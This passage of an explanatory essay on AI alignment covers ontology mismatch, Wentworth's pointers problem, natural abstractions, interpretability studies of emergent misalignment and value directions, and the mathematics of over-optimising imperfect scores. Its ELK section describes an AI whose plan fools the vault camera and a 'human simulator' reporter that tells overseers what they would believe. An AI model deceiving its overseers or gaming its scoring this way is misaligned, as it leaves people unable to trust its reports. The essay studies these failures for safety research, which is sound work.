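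| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc's AI had the goal of standing at the right end, which carries over perfectly to the new model. The last row adds a different goal, old cell 2, and the middle cell now gets half the full value. We can't tell from either model whether the programmers would agree with that. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ones.

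A well-known thought experiment in AI safety uses models that differ much more. In it, an AI with unlimited computing power has the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, because diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. But suppose the programmers know nothing about nuclear physics, and the AI can represent only universes whose most basic objects are atoms.

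When experiments reveal the atomic nucleus, a person would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep the same goal. This AI can't do that. The best explanation it can represent is a universe of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates nuclear physics and controls the AI's sensors. Its goal counts only diamonds made of indivisible atoms, so it would try to influence the imaginary universe outside the computer and place no value on diamonds in ours.

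An AI that could represent nuclei would still have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts towards diamond. That decision matters little, but the same kind of decision matters for the word "person". Someone who redefines a person as a bundle of abilities, such as empathy, planning and language, has to decide how much to value a chimpanzee, which has some of them. Translating a concept into new terms can therefore settle a moral question without anyone noticing. The AI could ask people to decide doubtful cases, as courts and conservationists did for whales, bees and giraffes, but it would first have to work out what corresponds to "people" in its new ontology.

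### What the words refer to

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that the difficulty arises even if nobody's model changes. Human eyes receive only light, so people have to infer trees, cars and other people's happiness. Most of what people value consists of such latent variables. People care about the true state of these variables, not only their own estimate of it. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is alive and happy, even though they will never find out.

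This makes values hard to learn from behaviour. An AI can't tell from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect. Asking people has problems too. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the person ranks it as highly as the others because the pictures don't show the genocide. In a few other worlds, news photographs show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. From these rankings, the AI may learn that people want to keep mass killings out of the news.

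The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead, but people often can't foresee the consequences. Some actions may fall outside their model of the world, as genetic engineering would have for a medieval farmer.

Some latent variables refer to nothing. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, no fact about the world can satisfy that value. "Tree" is more promising, because examining one tree reveals something about others, and even an alien could notice the pattern. But a matching variable in an AI is of little use until engineers can identify it. According to Wentworth, an AI that uses the human model of the world may predict poorly, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things people value may not be defined in that model.

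### The reporter in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the dilemma into a question about training. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. If a plan let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the forecast would look excellent. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the trick somehow.

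Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer. This training could produce either a direct translator, which finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's location and answers from them, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

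| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond visibly gone | "No" | "No" |
| Diamond gone, picture in front of the camera | "No" | "Yes" |

Cases like the last one can't be in the training data if the people labelling the answers would be fooled too. The two reporters therefore score equally well in training, and more examples of the same kind won't separate them. If the labellers make a mistake, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator reports the world as the predictor represents it.

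One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, because a translator needs only to locate a few concepts, while a human simulator needs a copy of a person's whole model of the world. But if the predictor works in terms of, say, quantum fields, locating a diamond in it may be more complicated than imitating a person. Another remedy is to let people adopt the most predictive model that training can find, then use it to label the hard cases. In the worst case, though, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people can't use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching human concepts to the AI's model, in the simplified case where that model is a network of probabilities.

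Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a further remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video.

These counterexamples show only that a training method could fail, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for worst cases. They thought a neat mismatch, such as an AI that thinks in terms of vibrating strings, was unlikely, and worried most about messy mismatches with no short explanation. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

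### Robins and weeds

The worst case would not arise if AI systems acquired our concepts in the ordinary course of learning. The premises of the hopeful argument are that capable models share natural abstractions and that human values, or the things they refer to, are among those abstractions. If both are true, engineers should be able to find the right concept inside an AI and build the AI's goal on that concept.

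The evidence supports the first premise for broad categories and for language models trained on much the same text, but gives much less support for fine distinctions. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides on the natural abstraction hypothesis, applies the hypothesis to "most human concepts", so value concepts could be among the exceptions even if the premise is true.

Whether they are depends on what kind of concept they are. Robins are a group because of causes in the world. They breed with one another and inherit the same genes, so they share hundreds of features that nobody used to define them. If a birdwatcher wrongly lists a thrush as a robin, a closer look at the bird will correct the mistake. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. The same dandelion is a weed to a man with a lawn and a crop to a neighbour who grows salad leaves, and no study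 of dandelions will show which of them is right. (Weeds do have some things in common, such as fast growth and plentiful seed, since plants like that spread easily into gardens.)

Value concepts fall at various points between "robin" and "weed". "Pain" is fairly close to "robin", because in many animals the same bodily processes link injury, distress and avoidance. "Theft" is closer to "weed", because whether riding away on a bicycle is theft depends on who owns it and what they agreed to, and communities make the rules of ownership. "Harm" falls between the two, because it covers both a broken leg and a ruined reputation.

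A defender of the hopeful argument can reply that any good model of people must represent weeds too. The concept predicts what gardeners will pull up or pay to kill, so it is a natural abstraction about gardeners even if it isn't one about plants. This is a good reply, and it fits how competently language models use words like "weed" and "theft".

But gardeners disagree about what counts as a weed, and a good model of them will contain many neighbouring concepts. It will represent what the man with the lawn calls a weed, what his neighbour calls one, and what either would say after mistaking one plant for another. The reply makes it likely that the AI contains a suitable concept, but it doesn't show which concept the goal should use. The human simulator in the vault example relies on one of these neighbouring concepts, what people would believe about the diamond.

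A system can also represent a concept without being guided by it. A pickpocket needs to know what people value, but uses that knowledge to steal from them. An AI that predicts people's behavior well may likewise represent their values in detail and use them only to make those predictions.

Even if a network has learned a human concept, we still have to find it. The theorem on natural latents guarantees a translation only under strict conditions, and training a sparse autoencoder twice doesn't always produce the same features.

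### Values inside language models

Experiments show that a model's behaviour can change easily while much of what it represents probably stays the same. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for this behaviour in separately fine-tuned models in 2025, and suppressed the behaviour across models.

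Haseeb and Tahir then looked for the components responsible. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations. Each copy has 368 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They ranked the heads in each copy by how much they moved the model's activity in the harmful direction. Three of the top five were the same in all three copies. If each set of five were chosen at random, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be less than one in a thousand.

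They next replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Harmful answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. The three copies also came from the same original model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained models would be. Haseeb and Tahir warn that the directions may partly reflect the style or content of the answers. Still, the results suggest that a model can represent harmfulness in general, since training on bad financial advice and on bad sports advice changed it in similar ways. If so, that supports the second premise of the hopeful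 argument, but it is little comfort, because a short course of training was enough to make the models use that representation to act harmfully.

What a model says about a value can also differ from how it acts. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten values in six language models. Detectors trained only on abstract descriptions of a value also recognised that value in stories about particular events, which suggests that the models connect the two. But altering the models' representations of a value changed their decisions about concrete cases without changing their interpretation of the abstract value. A model's good definition of fairness is therefore weak evidence of how it will decide a case.

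A direction that researchers find by looking for values may also be broader than they think. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direction that researchers found from a model's judgements of 175 value statements. Pushing the model's activity along that direction changed whether it rated news headlines as positive or negative. The direction may represent something like general approval, which would be a poor substitute for a concept such as consent.

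Many studies start with a list of human values and look for those values in models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn separate directions for the "foundations" of one psychological theory of morality, such as care and loyalty, before any training in good behaviour, and that the arrangement matches human judgement. But psychologists disagree about which values belong on the list. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses six foundations for practical reasons and mentions a rival theory with seven moral domains. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scores 106 models on a different set of ten values. These studies can show that human categories fit a model's activity or answers, but not that the model would have formed the same categories without the researchers' list.

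Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, also started from a human list but used models to work out how its items were related. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. For each value, they subtracted a model's average activity on answers that opposed the value from its average activity on answers that supported it. This gave one direction per value, and they compared the directions to make a table of how similar the 66 values were to one another. They did this for four base models from two families, each trained in two ways, and the tables had an average correlation of 0.84.

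Liu and colleagues also tested whether the similarities had practical consequences. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how often each model then sided with other values when two values conflicted. Suppose a model sided with honesty in 60% of conflicts before it was trained on fairness, and in 80% afterwards. The training closed half the remaining gap to 100%, so the score is 0.5. If honesty had fallen by half, from 60% to 30%, the score would be −0.5.

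The similarity of two values in a model's activity predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.45, compared with only 0.05 for the similarity of their written descriptions. Two values with similar descriptions may therefore be largely unrelated in a model's behaviour, which is a mild ontology mismatch between the people who write a list of values and the models they train on it.

Liu and colleagues tried grouping the values with the averaging rule that Sokal and Michener had used on bees, but a different clustering method gave more distinct groups. That method sorted a longer list of 266 values into four groups: emotional support for users, rigour, concern for society, and integrity. These groups predicted the side effects of training better than groups based on descriptions did.

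The agreement between models is impressive, but Liu and colleagues call it preliminary evidence of a shared arrangement of values. The models may agree partly because language models learn from much the same text, and these were also fine-tuned for the same values. The study did not compare the models' arrangement with one made by people.

### Learning what people approve of

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether judging similarity the way people do helps a machine learn human values. If a robot gets a mild penalty for stealing sweets, it should also avoid worse acts of the same kind without having to try them. It can do this only if it sees the same acts as similar that people do.

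The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. Some people rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and others rated how similar the two actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs. A simple learning program then trained on 25 of the actions. It chose from ten at a time, received a morality score for its choice, and used a fixed similarity table to estimate the scores of the rest. It then made 1,000 choices among the other 25 actions without feedback.

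| Similarity table | Average morality of new choices | Choices rated below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of the description | 51.6 | 438 |

Wynn and colleagues also used similarity tables from language models. The closer a model's table was to the human one, the better the program did on new actions, with a correlation of 0.63. The pattern held for nine of the ten qualities they tested, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because this varies from person to person, as what counts as a weed does.

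Other results are less encouraging. The best language model's table correlated with the human one at only about 0.40. In simulations, a table that was different enough from the correct one was worse than no table. When nine language models chose the actions themselves, the link between human-like similarities and good choices was weak, at 0.1, partly because the models already chose well. The human ratings were averages from English speakers in the United States, so the experiment couldn't show whose values a program should learn when people disagree. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)".

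### Choosing the highest score

A concept that matches the human one closely on average can still fail when an AI uses it to score many plans and choose the highest-scoring one. A plan can score highly because it is good or because its score is wrong, and the AI finds more plans of both kinds as it searches harder.

Suppose that each plan's score *S* is its true value *V* plus an error *E*. Both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, both average zero, and the error has nothing to do with the value. If *r* is the correlation between score and true value, then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value is *r*², and so

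$$E[V\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s=r^2 s$$

The expected true value of the top-scoring plan is therefore 56% of its score when *r* is 0.75 and 25% when *r* is 0.5. The table gives the expected results in standard deviations of true value.

| Plans compared | Correlation | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
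| 1,000 | 0.75 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *r* for a real AI's concept of harm. They also assume fairly favourable conditions, in which the chosen plan is always worse than its score suggests but a wider search still finds better plans. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's essay, says that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough to optimise. That is too pessimistic if errors are normally distributed and independent of value.

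It is much more plausible if errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 also fools the scoring system, like the picture in front of the vault's camera, and gains 20 extra points. The correlation falls only from 0.75 to 0.74. But among a million plans, about a hundred have the bonus, and one of them will score highest. Its expected true value is 1.9, about half of what it would have been without the bonuses. If the bonuses also vary widely in size, the top-scoring plan will usually be the one with the largest bonus, and its expected true value will fall towards zero, the same as for a plan picked at random. It could be lower still if bad plans are the most likely to fool the system.

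A second score helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.5 between score and true value, averaging two scores with independent errors raises the top-scoring option's true value from 25% to 40% of its score. If the second model makes the same errors as the first, it stays at 25%.
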